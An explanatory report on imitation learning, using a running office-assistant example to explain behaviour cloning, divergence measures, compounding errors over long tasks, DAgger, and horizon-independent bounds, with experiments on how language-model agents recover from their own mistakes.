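# How far a learned imitation can diverge from the humans it copies

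## What is a learned imitation of a person, and in what ways can it be wrong?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from records of someone else acting. Engineers use it when a task is easy to demonstrate but hard to write down as a goal. They have used it for self-driving cars and helicopter flight, and large language models begin in much the same way, as imitations of text that people wrote. No such copy is exact, and how far it can differ from the original matters for two reasons. It affects ordinary reliability, and one argument for the safety of these systems depends on the copy behaving much as the original would.

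The *demonstrator* is the person or people whose behaviour a program copies, and the *imitator* is the trained model that then chooses actions in their place. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses these terms. Most other researchers call the demonstrator the "expert", which is a little misleading because the theory does not require the demonstrator to be any good. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) explicitly allows an arbitrary demonstrator. The demonstrator and imitator each have a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *trajectory* is one complete run of situations and actions, such as a work session or a conversation, and its number of steps is the *horizon*, written H.

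As a running example, suppose a company trains an office assistant on 1,000,000 recorded sessions of its human clerks dealing with customers. Each session has 100 steps (H = 100), so the records hold 100 million actions, such as opening a file, sending a reply or changing an address. In one session in a billion, a clerk wrongly erases a customer's records. The expected number of such sessions in the training data is 0.001, so the data almost certainly contain none. The set of all sessions with a wrongful erasure is a *bad event*, a set of trajectories that one wants to avoid and that the demonstrator produces with very small probability.

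The safety argument is that people almost never do catastrophic things, so a good imitator, which does what people do with about the same probabilities, will almost never do them either. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a similar conclusion, that advanced imitation learners would likely not cause human extinction.

The answer depends mostly on what "good" means. An assistant that wrongly erased records in one session in a million would be hard to tell from the clerks by watching it work, yet it would make that mistake a thousand times as often. At ten million sessions a day, the clerks' rate gives one erasure every hundred days and the assistant's gives ten a day. The question also matters for systems that are not pure imitators. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading language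 models as agents that pursue a reward while a penalty keeps them close to a purely predictive "base policy". The safety of the finished system then depends partly on the safety of the underlying imitation.

### Behaviour cloning and log-loss

The simplest way to build an imitator is *behaviour cloning*, which treats imitation purely as prediction. For each step in the recorded sessions, the training program shows the model the situation and adjusts the model to raise the probability of the action the clerk took. The model has no further contact with the clerks and never tries an action of its own during training.

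The usual penalty in this procedure is the *log-loss*: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action actually taken. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the clerk's action a probability of 0.8 incurs a penalty of 0.22. At a probability of 0.2 the penalty is 1.61, at 0.001 it is 6.91, and at zero it is infinite. Training looks for the policy π that makes the total as small as possible:

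total loss = the sum, over all sessions and all steps, of −log π(action taken | situation)

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is an instance of the same thing. In this stage of training, a developer takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on prompts paired with answers that people wrote. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it draws each token from a distribution that depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. So the situation is the prompt plus the unfinished answer, the action is the next token, the trajectory is the complete answer, and the horizon is its length in tokens. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is a product over its tokens:

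π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_H₋₁)

Fine-tuning minimizes −log π(y | x). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, with one term per token, and that sum is the behaviour cloning loss above. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) therefore formulate supervised fine-tuning as behaviour cloning in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, make the same point about next-token prediction in general, which includes the earlier training on raw text. The language case is simpler in one way, because the next situation is always the old one with the chosen token added, whereas the office assistant's next situation depends on a customer's unpredictable reply.

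### Four sources of error

A copy made this way can be wrong for four reasons, which call for different remedies.

One source of error is too little data, which more recordings would fix. Suppose that only three of the million sessions concern a customer who has died and whose heirs want the account closed, and that in all three the clerk passed the case to the legal department. Across the whole staff, perhaps 70 percent of clerks would have done so, and the rest would have closed the account themselves. Three out of three would then happen by chance about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), but an imitator that fits those three sessions closely will pass such cases to the legal department more often than the clerks do.

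More recordings cannot fix a model that is unable to represent the person. Suppose a customer asks at step 2 for an old address to stay on file, and the clerk remembers this at step 90. A model that takes in only the latest twenty steps cannot reproduce this behaviour, whatever its parameter values. Rohatgi and colleagues give a similar example from robotics, where the demonstrator acts on the full history and the model only on the present situation. For language, they give the example of a model with limited capacity imitating the distribution of all text on the internet. A case is *misspecified* when no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the demonstrator exactly, and *realizable* when some setting does. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) makes explicit that the error from misspecification persists even with infinite training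 data.

Training can also fall short of what the model and the data allow. The company stops training when the budget is spent, and the assistant still mixes up two similar forms that the clerks always tell apart, though longer training on the same records would have fixed this. Some shortfall of this sort is normal for neural networks. Zeng and colleagues note that the loss of such models cannot be minimized exactly, and that they know of no study of how the resulting errors affect performance. This gap matters because many of the guarantees in this field assume exact minimization.

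Finally, the imitator may meet situations that are absent from the data. For example, the company may replace its customer database a month after the recording ends, or the assistant may open a duplicate account, which no clerk ever did, and have to continue the session from there. The log-loss adds up penalties only over recorded situations, so two models with identical losses may act quite differently in a session with a duplicate account. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, lists this as a limitation of every variant of behaviour cloning. The duplicate account is the more troublesome example because the imitator's own error created the unfamiliar situation, and small errors can grow in this way.

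Standard learning theory has names for only three of these. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, bound the expected excess loss of a trained network, compared with the best conceivable predictor, by a sum:

excess loss ≤ approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimization error

The statistical error is the largest difference, across all models in the class, between a model's average loss on the sample and its average loss on the population the sample came from. The optimization error is the amount by which the trained model's loss on the sample exceeds the lowest loss any model in the class could reach on it. These two errors and the approximation error all concern situations of the kind found in the data, so a bound of this form does not limit the error in the cases of the new database and the duplicate account.

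In this report, "approximation error" means the whole gap between copy and original, from all four sources together. This is closer to what people usually mean when they say that a model copies human behaviour only approximately. In learning theory, the term covers only the loss that arises because the model can't represent its target, which this report calls misspecification.

### Measuring the gap

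Measuring the gap requires a distance between two probability distributions. Suppose that at one step the clerks answer a request themselves with probability 0.9 and forward it to a colleague with probability 0.1, while the assistant answers with probability 0.8 and forwards with probability 0.2. Let P be the clerks' distribution and Q the assistant's.

*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q, here ½(|0.9 − 0.8| + |0.1 − 0.2|) = 0.1. It is the easiest of the measures to interpret because it equals the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under P and Q.

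*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and it has a direction. From demonstrator to imitator it is

KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037

and from imitator to demonstrator it is

KL(Q‖P) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.044

The divergence measured from demonstrator to imitator is often called forward KL. The assistant's average log-loss at this step is 0.362. An exact copy of the clerks would still score 0.325, because the clerks' choices vary. The difference, 0.037, is the forward KL. Minimizing log-loss is therefore the same as minimizing forward KL, as Zeng and colleagues show for fine-tuning.

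The loss alone is therefore not enough to judge the quality of a copy. In *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), for example, researchers fine-tuned an open language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on observed human responses so that it could stand in for an inventory manager. The loss fell from 1.9234 to 0.3473 in three passes through the data. Some of the remaining loss is presumably human variability and some is error, but the total does not separate them. Because the researchers trained on the full dataset, the figure also does not measure how well the model predicts responses it has not seen.

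*Squared Hellinger distance* is the integral of the squared difference of the square roots of the two probability densities. With two actions the integral is a sum:

(√0.9 − √0.8)² + (√0.1 − √0.2)² ≈ 0.020

Foster and colleagues use this form, which ranges from 0 to 2. Some papers, including *A Short Information-Theoretic Analysis of Linear Auto-Regressive Learning* (2024), put a factor of one half in front, which gives 0.010 for the same pair. Bounds from different papers can differ by a factor of two for this reason alone.

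The measures are linked by standard inequalities, which are listed in an appendix to *Statistical Windows in Testing for the Initial Distribution* (2018). Total variation is at least half the squared Hellinger distance and at most the Hellinger distance itself. It is also at most the square root of half the KL divergence. So if any one of these measures is small, total variation is small too. But KL divergence can be infinite while the others are tiny, as in the middle column below, where the clerks never take some action and the assistant takes it once in a hundred times.

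| Measure | One step: clerks 0.9 / 0.1, assistant 0.8 / 0.2 | One step: clerks 1 / 0, assistant 0.99 / 0.01 | The first choice, repeated independently 100 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| KL, demonstrator to imitator | 0.037 | 0.010 | 3.67 |
| KL, imitator to demonstrator | 0.044 | infinite | 4.44 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.020 | 0.010 | 1.27 |

The direction of KL that behaviour cloning minimizes penalizes a model only mildly for giving some probability to an action that people never take, but severely for ruling out something that people do. Zeng and colleagues describe the result as "mode covering", meaning that the learned distribution spreads over everything in the demonstrations and may spread beyond them. The other direction of KL would be more convenient for someone who worries about actions that people almost never take.

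The last column of the table introduces a distinction that much of the theory depends on. *Per-step error* is how often, or how much, the imitator departs from the demonstrator in situations that the demonstrator visits. *Trajectory-level distance* is the distance between the distributions of whole runs that the two produce. If a session repeated the same answer-or-forward choice 100 times independently, total variation would be 0.1 at every step and about 0.85 for the session. About 7 percent of the clerks' sessions would have at least 15 forwarded requests, compared with about 92 percent of the assistant's.

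Where people vary, a raw count of disagreements overstates the assistant's per-step error. Two clerks who both follow the 0.9 / 0.1 policy will disagree with each other at 18 percent of such steps, and the assistant will disagree with a clerk at 26 percent. The count is a fair measure where the clerks always do the same thing in the same situation. Suppose the assistant departs from them there at one step in a thousand, independently at each step. The chance of at least one departure in a 100-step session is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. After the first departure, the assistant may be in a situation that no clerk ever recorded, and its error rate there may be far from one in a thousand.

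## Why do small mistakes grow once the imitator acts on its own?

An assistant that has opened a duplicate account, which no clerk ever did, may post the customer's payment to the empty account and then send a reminder for a bill the customer has already paid. Each action takes the session further from anything in the records. In ordinary prediction, a mistake doesn't affect later inputs. A program that misreads one X-ray still gets the next X-ray from the same hospital. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, trace the difference to the usual assumption that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, which fails when a learned policy influences its own future inputs.

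Engineers ran into this problem in the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van from camera images. A good driver keeps the van in the middle of the lane, so records of good driving contain almost no examples of getting back from the edge. To supply them, Pomerleau used a computer to shift and rotate the camera images as if the van had drifted, and paired each altered image with the steering angle that would bring the van back to the middle. That angle was easy to calculate from the geometry of the road, but there is no comparable formula for what a clerk would do about a duplicate account.

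### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell expressed this worry as a theorem. Suppose the clerks always do the same thing in the same situation, and at each step of a clerk's session the assistant would choose a different action with probability at most e. Suppose also that each step has a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 for every step that someone must redo.

Until its first error, the assistant does exactly what a clerk would have done, so it is still in a situation that the clerks visit. The chance that the first error comes at any particular step is therefore at most e. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that the assistant has made an error by step t is at most te, whether or not the errors are independent.

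Now assume the worst about what follows, namely that every step from the first error onwards costs a full unit. The expected extra cost at step t is then at most te, and over the whole session it is at most

e × (1 + 2 + … + H) = eH(H + 1)/2

which is of order H squared. Doubling the length of the session roughly quadruples the bound. With e = 0.001 the figures are as follows.

| | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
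| --- | --- | --- |
| Bound on the chance of any departure, He | 0.1 | 1 |
| Exact chance, if errors are independent | 0.095 | 0.63 |
| Bound on the extra cost, eH(H + 1)/2 | 5.05 | 500.5 |
| Exact extra cost, if errors are independent and the first one ruins the rest | 4.9 | 368 |

The total loss over a session of H steps cannot exceed H, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the bound as the smaller of H and eH², up to a constant factor.

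The theorem usually appears with H²e in place of eH(H + 1)/2, as in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011). The larger bound is needed when e is only an average over the session, because the errors may be concentrated at the start. Suppose the first step is to choose between two accounts under the same name, and all later steps are work on whichever account is open. The assistant opens the wrong account in a tenth of sessions and never errs in the right one. Averaged over the 100 steps of a clerk's session, its error rate is 0.001. But all 100 steps are wasted in one session out of ten, so the expected number of wasted steps is 10, which equals H²e, and no better bound can follow from the average error rate alone.

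The quadratic growth can occur without bunching. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen from sequence prediction. Its formula matches a process in which an error swaps two symbols and the output stays wrong until another error swaps them back. At e = 0.001, the expected number of wrong symbols is 4.7 in a sequence of 100 and 284 in a sequence of 1,000.

These examples show what a policy with a small error rate can do, but not that behaviour cloning would produce such a policy. On Ross and Bagnell's example it would not, because, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, a single recorded trajectory is enough for behaviour cloning to match the demonstrator perfectly. They also show that no learning method can avoid growth with the square of the number of steps, H, in the worst case. For every method there is a task on which the expected shortfall from the demonstrator's performance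 is at least of order |S|H²/N, where |S| is the number of possible situations and N the number of recorded trajectories. The difficulty comes from situations missing from the records, where the learner has to guess and, in the worst case, can't undo a wrong guess. Behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the demonstrator is deterministic, and comes within a logarithmic factor of it otherwise. A learner that knows in advance how the environment responds to each action can reduce the H² to H^(3/2).

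These worst cases are not necessarily typical. Foster, Block and Misra later found conditions under which the error bound does not depend on the horizon. In the control of physical movement, however, the error can grow exponentially.

### Accumulated cost and the chance of any departure

The accumulated cost grows with the square of the session's length, while the chance that the session contains any departure grows only linearly, as H × e. Discussions of compounding error often miss this distinction. The cost grows faster because a longer session has more steps at which the imitator can go wrong and more steps left for a mistake to spoil.

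For a harm that happens once, such as a wrongful erasure, the linear bound is the relevant one. The assistant and the clerk behave identically until the first departure, so the assistant's chance of erasing records exceeds the clerk's by at most He. When the clerks vary, if the total variation distance between the assistant's actions and theirs is at most e at every step in the situations the clerks visit, then the distance between whole trajectories is at most He, and so is the gap in the probability of any event. This bound is still far too weak for the safety argument, because at H = 100 and e = 0.001 it permits an erasure in one session in ten, while the clerks' rate is one in a billion.

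### DAgger: recording what the demonstrator would have done

The obvious remedy is to collect data on the situations that the imitator gets itself into. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the method for this that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. For the office assistant it would work like this:

1. The clerks work some sessions, and the company trains a first assistant on the records.
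2. The assistant works a batch of new sessions itself.
3. For each situation that came up, a clerk writes down what they would have done there.
4. The company adds these answers to all the earlier records, trains a new assistant on the whole collection and goes back to step 2.

After several rounds, the company keeps the version that does best in validation. In the early rounds, it can let a clerk make some of the choices, because a poor first assistant acting alone would fill the records with situations that a later one will never reach.

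How much this helps depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. Ross and colleagues measure this with a number, u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost of a session if the demonstrator takes over immediately. If a clerk needs two steps to close the wrong account and open the right one, u is 2. If the action destroys the only copy of the customer's file, a clerk may be unable to do anything useful in the rest of the session, and u is close to H.

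The bound then comes from swapping the clerk for the assistant one step at a time. Compare a session in which the assistant takes the first t steps and a clerk finishes with one in which the assistant takes only the first t − 1. Only one choice has changed hands, and it adds cost only if the assistant chooses differently from the clerk, in which case it adds at most u. It takes H such swaps to get from an all-clerk session to an all-assistant session, so

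extra cost ≤ uHe′

where e′ is the assistant's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, at least one of the assistants comes within a constant of this bound. With u = 2, e′ = 0.001 and H = 1,000, uHe′ is 2, whereas the quadratic bound was about 500.

The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because e and e′ are different quantities. In the theorem, e′ comes from the best single policy for all the situations gathered over all the rounds, including strange ones, and a limited model may do worse on that mixture than on the clerks' sessions alone. DAgger also doesn't help when u is close to H. Rajaraman and colleagues' worst case applies even to learners that may consult the demonstrator throughout, so asking for advice does not in general prevent errors from growing with the square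 of H. It helps when the demonstrator could have recovered from the mistake and the imitator can learn how.

The original experiments used video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person demonstrated steering on a track that floats in space, and a linear controller learned to steer from 25-by-19-pixel images. Extra demonstration laps did not improve behaviour cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually mixes learned policies into the demonstrator's, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

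In Super Mario Bros. the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the state of the game. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right against one. The cloned controller often got stuck there. DAgger raised the average distance travelled to about 3,000 units on stages roughly 4,250 long. The gain was much smaller in a third experiment, on reading handwritten words letter by letter, where accuracy rose from 83.6 to 85.5 percent. Only a small part of the input in that task depended on the program's own earlier output, so its mistakes had little effect on later inputs.

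### LeCun's argument that accuracy decays exponentially

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used similar arithmetic to argue that language models have no future in their present form. In a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun supposes that each new token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

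P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

At e = 0.01 this halves every 69 tokens, and at e = 0.001 every 693. In the slides, LeCun calls the problem unfixable without a major redesign. He repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun Calls Auto-Regressive LLMs Doomed at NYU Seminar*.

The formula gives the chance of getting through without any departure, and for small e and short answers it is close to 1 − He. Unlike the Ross and Bagnell argument, it needs the errors to be independent, which LeCun calls "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, an interview from the same month as the lecture. It also assumes that an answer can't be correct after its first error. Ross and Bagnell's bound uses this as a pessimistic assumption, but LeCun presents it as a description of real systems. Fridman asked whether answers might return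 to the truth because it is well represented in the training data. LeCun said no, because training can cover only a tiny share of the prompts people could write. That is a reason to expect a large e on unusual prompts, but it doesn't show that an error, once made, is permanent.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the model of errors behind it. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and a probability r of getting back on track at each step. Miranda reports no test of this model, but an example shows how much r matters. With e = 0.001 and r = 0.3, the system spends about 3.3 of 1,000 steps off track, compared with 368 when recovery is impossible. The average recovery time, 1/r, plays much the same role here as u does in the DAgger bound.

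Another reply is that some tokens matter more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) divides them into a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, where errors are likely, and many others that grammar and the preceding text nearly determine. If the number of key tokens grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, accuracy falls as a power of the length, which is far slower than exponential decay. That growth rate is a hypothesis, and it seems more plausible for an essay that elaborates one idea than for a ledger in which every line can be wrong.

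Even taken at face value, the formula also supports an optimistic conclusion. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve it for the task length that a model completes with probability s. That length is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step, so cutting the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent makes the feasible task about ten times as long. If the error rate e is small enough, the exponential decay may not matter at the task lengths people need.

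### What happens when a language model sees its own errors

Experiments on language models support the critics of the independence assumption, but the results are worse for the models than the assumption implies. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best performer, had less than a 50 percent chance of having made no mistakes. Its accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on, which would not happen if e were constant.

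A longer context could explain the decline by itself, so the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Larger models handled long contexts better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors. But they too became less accurate when the history was full of mistakes.

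Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from the training objective. A model trained to predict text learns to continue the text it is given, and the most plausible continuation of a page of wrong sums is another wrong sum. If they are right, part of the effect is accurate imitation. Someone who has just made ten mistakes in a row is probably careless and will make more, so a model that copies human text faithfully will make more too, even though the first mistake was its own.

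The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held up even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have weakened the tendency to continue the context, or that removing earlier reasoning from the history may let the model treat each turn afresh. Deleting the history also helped models without such reasoning. Like DAgger, reinforcement learning trains a model in situations that its own actions have produced. The lookup-and-addition task is artificial, but an appendix also reports self-conditioning on more realistic agent benchmarks.

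An error can also persist without making new errors more likely. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps and number each record as it went. Without interference, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history. Sixteen to twenty steps later, the numbering was still off by 10 in all 20 runs. The model correctly added one to the previous number each time, so every new number was wrong even though the model made no further mistake. Each wrong number corresponds to the one unit of loss per step that Ross and Bagnell assumed. When a reminder of the true count preceded each message, the numbering was correct again within two steps in all 20 runs.

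Telling a model about its error does not always help. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. After a command failed and returned an error message, all six became more likely to issue the same command again, and the odds of each token in the command rose by a factor of 2.8. Most of the effect went away when the software described the failed command instead of quoting it, which suggests that the models were copying words from their input. *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival-game benchmark whose entrants include Claude Opus 5.5, found that most agents eventually recover from errors that the game reports, though often after much trial and error. They did worse when no error message prompted them to act, such as when they had to prepare for something several stages ahead.

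In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) give the best available figures on recovery. They identified 1,403 errors in recorded runs of agents operating computers and websites, and checked whether the agent corrected each one without help. The agents recovered from 54.8 percent of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8 percent on web tasks. Recovery typically took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, although the slowest took 78 steps. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6 percent of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9 percent.

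So errors in these systems are often not fatal, and (1 − e)ⁿ models them poorly. But agents left nearly half of their errors unrepaired on the desktop and two thirds on the web. A single recovery rate r would not describe this well either, because errors seem to be of two kinds, some that an agent fixes almost at once and others that it may never fix. Among runs with at least one error, agents completed the task 60.0 percent of the time when they had repaired every error and 20.6 percent of the time when they had repaired none. Some of that difference probably reflects task difficulty, since a hard task makes both recovery and completion less likely.

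## When does imitation stay accurate over long tasks?

The quadratic bound limits how much damage a given error rate per step can do over a long session. But the assistant's error rate results from training, and it trained on whole sessions. Foster and colleagues use this fact to prove a bound that does not include the session's length. Their bound holds for ordinary behaviour cloning, without further help from the demonstrator, as long as training uses log-loss and the case is realizable.

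### Why log-loss training works on whole sessions

Write x for a situation and a for an action. Under a policy π, the probability of a complete session is

P(session) = P(x₁) × π(a₁ | x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | x₂) × … × π(a_H | x_H)

The factors written P describe the customers and the database, so they do not depend on the policy. The negative logarithm of the whole product is therefore the log-loss summed over the steps of the session, plus a term that training cannot change. So the policy with the lowest total log-loss is also the one that makes the recorded sessions most probable. Choosing this policy is maximum likelihood estimation, a standard statistical method whose accuracy depends on the number of independent observations. Each session is one observation, so the company has a million observations however long the sessions are.

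Let Π be the set of candidate policies that training chooses from, |Π| the number of candidates and n the number of recorded sessions. If the clerks' own policy is in Π and training finds the lowest loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ

squared Hellinger distance between the assistant's sessions and the clerks' ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

To prove this, take a wrong candidate whose sessions lie at squared Hellinger distance D² from the clerks'. For each recorded session, divide its probability under the candidate by its probability under the clerks' policy, and take the square root. This number averages 1 − D²/2 over the clerks' sessions. For n independent sessions, the product of these numbers therefore averages (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). Training can select the wrong candidate only if the product is at least 1, and the chance of that is no larger than the product's average.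 Adding these chances over all candidates at least this far from the clerks gives at most |Π|e^(−nD²/2), which is below δ when D² exceeds 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

Suppose log(|Π|/δ) is 1,000 for the office assistant. The bound is then 2 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 2. If the clerks always do the same thing in the same situation, Foster and colleagues show that the chance of any departure in a session is at most four times this bound, or 0.8 percent. If the clerks vary, the total variation distance between whole sessions is at most √0.002, or about 0.045. Both figures are far above the clerks' erasure rate of one in a billion, but neither would change if the sessions were ten times as long.

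The value of 1,000 makes the bound look tighter than it would be for a large network. With δ = 0.01, it allows about 10⁴³² candidates, as many as the settings of some 1,400 on-off switches. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has vastly more settings, and counting them all would put the bound at about 22,000, which is useless when the maximum is 2. Foster and colleagues give a version for infinite sets that counts only candidates that differ noticeably, and it produces small numbers for some simple families of policies. They leave open how to measure the relevant complexity for an arbitrary policy class.

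### What the older analysis missed

The older argument first bounded the assistant's average error rate per step, which is log(|Π|/δ)/n = 0.001 in the example. It then multiplied this bound by the session length to allow for the worst that could follow an error. For clerks who never vary, the results compare as follows.

| | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of any departure, older bound (He) | 0.1 | 1 |
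| Chance of any departure, whole-session bound | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Wasted steps per session, older bound (H²e) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Wasted steps per session, whole-session bound | 0.8 | 8 |

Each step of the older argument cannot be improved in some cases, but those cases differ from step to step. An error rate of 0.001 per step could mean that one session in a thousand goes wrong at every step, or that one session in ten goes wrong at a single step. Multiplying by the session length is necessary only when the errors are spread thinly over many sessions, as in the earlier example of an assistant that opens the wrong account in a tenth of sessions and wastes all the steps that follow. But a million recordings would rule out that assistant, because a candidate that departs from the clerks in a tenth of sessions has a chance of only 0.9^1,000,000 of agreeing with all the records. The candidates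 that can remain after training are wrong in very few sessions, though they may be wrong at every step of those sessions.

This reasoning doesn't strictly need the log-loss. Foster and colleagues point out that if every candidate is deterministic and training reproduces every recorded action, counting mistakes leads to a similar bound. But if training leaves a share ε of recorded steps wrong, the penalty can again be as large as ε times the session length times the largest possible penalty for a session. With log-loss, an imperfect fit adds only a multiple of the excess loss, without the factor of session length.

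However, that robustness is partly due to the theorem measuring excess loss per session rather than per step. If training leaves an excess loss of 0.0001 per step, the total over 100 steps is 0.01, which adds 0.02 to the bound on squared Hellinger distance. That is ten times the 0.002 that comes from limited data. Over 1,000 steps, it adds 0.2. If the excess loss per step is constant, as it may well be for large networks, the bound again grows with session length.

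LeCun's formula, (1 − e)ⁿ, is correct for a fixed e, but e changes with the length of the training sessions. If at most 0.8 percent of sessions contain a departure, the average chance of a first departure at any one step is at most 0.00008 for 100-step sessions and 0.000008 for 1,000-step sessions. This improvement requires more data, because a million of the longer sessions contain ten times as many recorded actions. "Horizon-independent" refers to the number of sessions, and an assistant trained only on short sessions gets no guarantee for long ones.

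### Where the length comes back

The formula does not contain the length H, but log |Π| can grow with H. Suppose the company trained 100 unrelated models, one for each action in a session. Π would then include every combination of the candidates for each model, so the logarithms add up. If each model contributes 1,000, the total is 100,000 and the bound rises from 0.002 to 0.2. Language models avoid this because transformers, the networks they usually use, apply the same parameters at every position. But sharing parameters helps only if the task does not become more complicated as it gets longer.

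The bound on lost performance also depends on a session's length when costs accumulate, because it is proportional to R, the largest total cost a session can have. If all that matters is whether the customer's problem was solved, R is 1 whatever the length. If every step can waste a unit of work, R equals H, and the bound grows in proportion to H, as in the last row of the table above.

No method can remove this linear growth in general. Foster and colleagues prove this with an example that, in office terms, has two types of customer. Nearly all are ordinary, but a fraction of about 1/(56n) belong to a rare type, for whom the clerks follow one of two possible rules throughout the session. The n recorded sessions probably include no such customer, so the imitator has to guess the rule, and a wrong guess adds H to its loss. The expected loss is therefore of order H/n. Letting the imitator consult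 a clerk during its n training sessions doesn't help, since it probably won't meet such a customer then either.

### Demonstrators who vary

Copying people takes more data when they do not always do the same thing in the same situation. If the clerks follow a fixed rule on some type of refund, one recorded case is enough to learn it. If they approve such refunds half of the time, the share approved in 10,000 recorded cases will typically differ from the true rate by about half a percentage point, and halving that error takes four times as many cases.

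The Hellinger bound holds whether or not the clerks are deterministic, but it gives a weaker guarantee about behaviour when they vary. For deterministic clerks, the chance of any departure is at most four times the *squared* distance, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For clerks who vary, the gap in the probability of an event can be as large as the distance itself, which shrinks only as 1/√n. Bringing the guarantee down to 0.001 in the running example would take 8 million sessions from deterministic clerks or 2 billion from clerks who vary.

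| Demonstrator and model | Sessions needed, total cost capped | Sessions needed, cost at every step | Data to halve the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic, shared parameters | independent of H | grows as H | 2 times |
| Deterministic, separate parameters | grows as H | grows as H² | 2 times |
| Varying, shared parameters | independent of H | grows as H² | 4 times |

So error again grows quadratically with task length when the demonstrators are human and penalties add up over the task, even if the model uses the same parameters at every step. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case, even with access to the demonstrator.

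The worst case requires variation that matters, though. Up to constants, their bound on the loss of performance is

√(σ² log(|Π|/δ) / n) + R log(n) × log(|Π|/δ) / n

where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the result. At each step, take the difference between the outcome one would expect before seeing the clerk's choice and the outcome one would expect after it. Then σ² is the average of the squared differences, added up over the session. A clerk who opens some letters with "Dear" and others with "Hello" adds nothing to σ², while a clerk who tosses a coin over refunds may add a lot. When σ² is zero, only the faster 1/n term remains. And σ² never exceeds the variance of the session's total result, so it does not grow with length if the total is capped. If costs do accumulate but no single action changes the expected outcome by more than a fixed amount, σ² grows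 only in proportion to H, and so does the number of sessions needed.

*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) summarizes the lower bound as showing that the slow rate is inevitable if the demonstrator may be suboptimal, meaning that they may sometimes choose the worse of two options. The formula for σ² explains this condition. A perfect clerk would vary only between equally good actions, and that variation doesn't affect the result.

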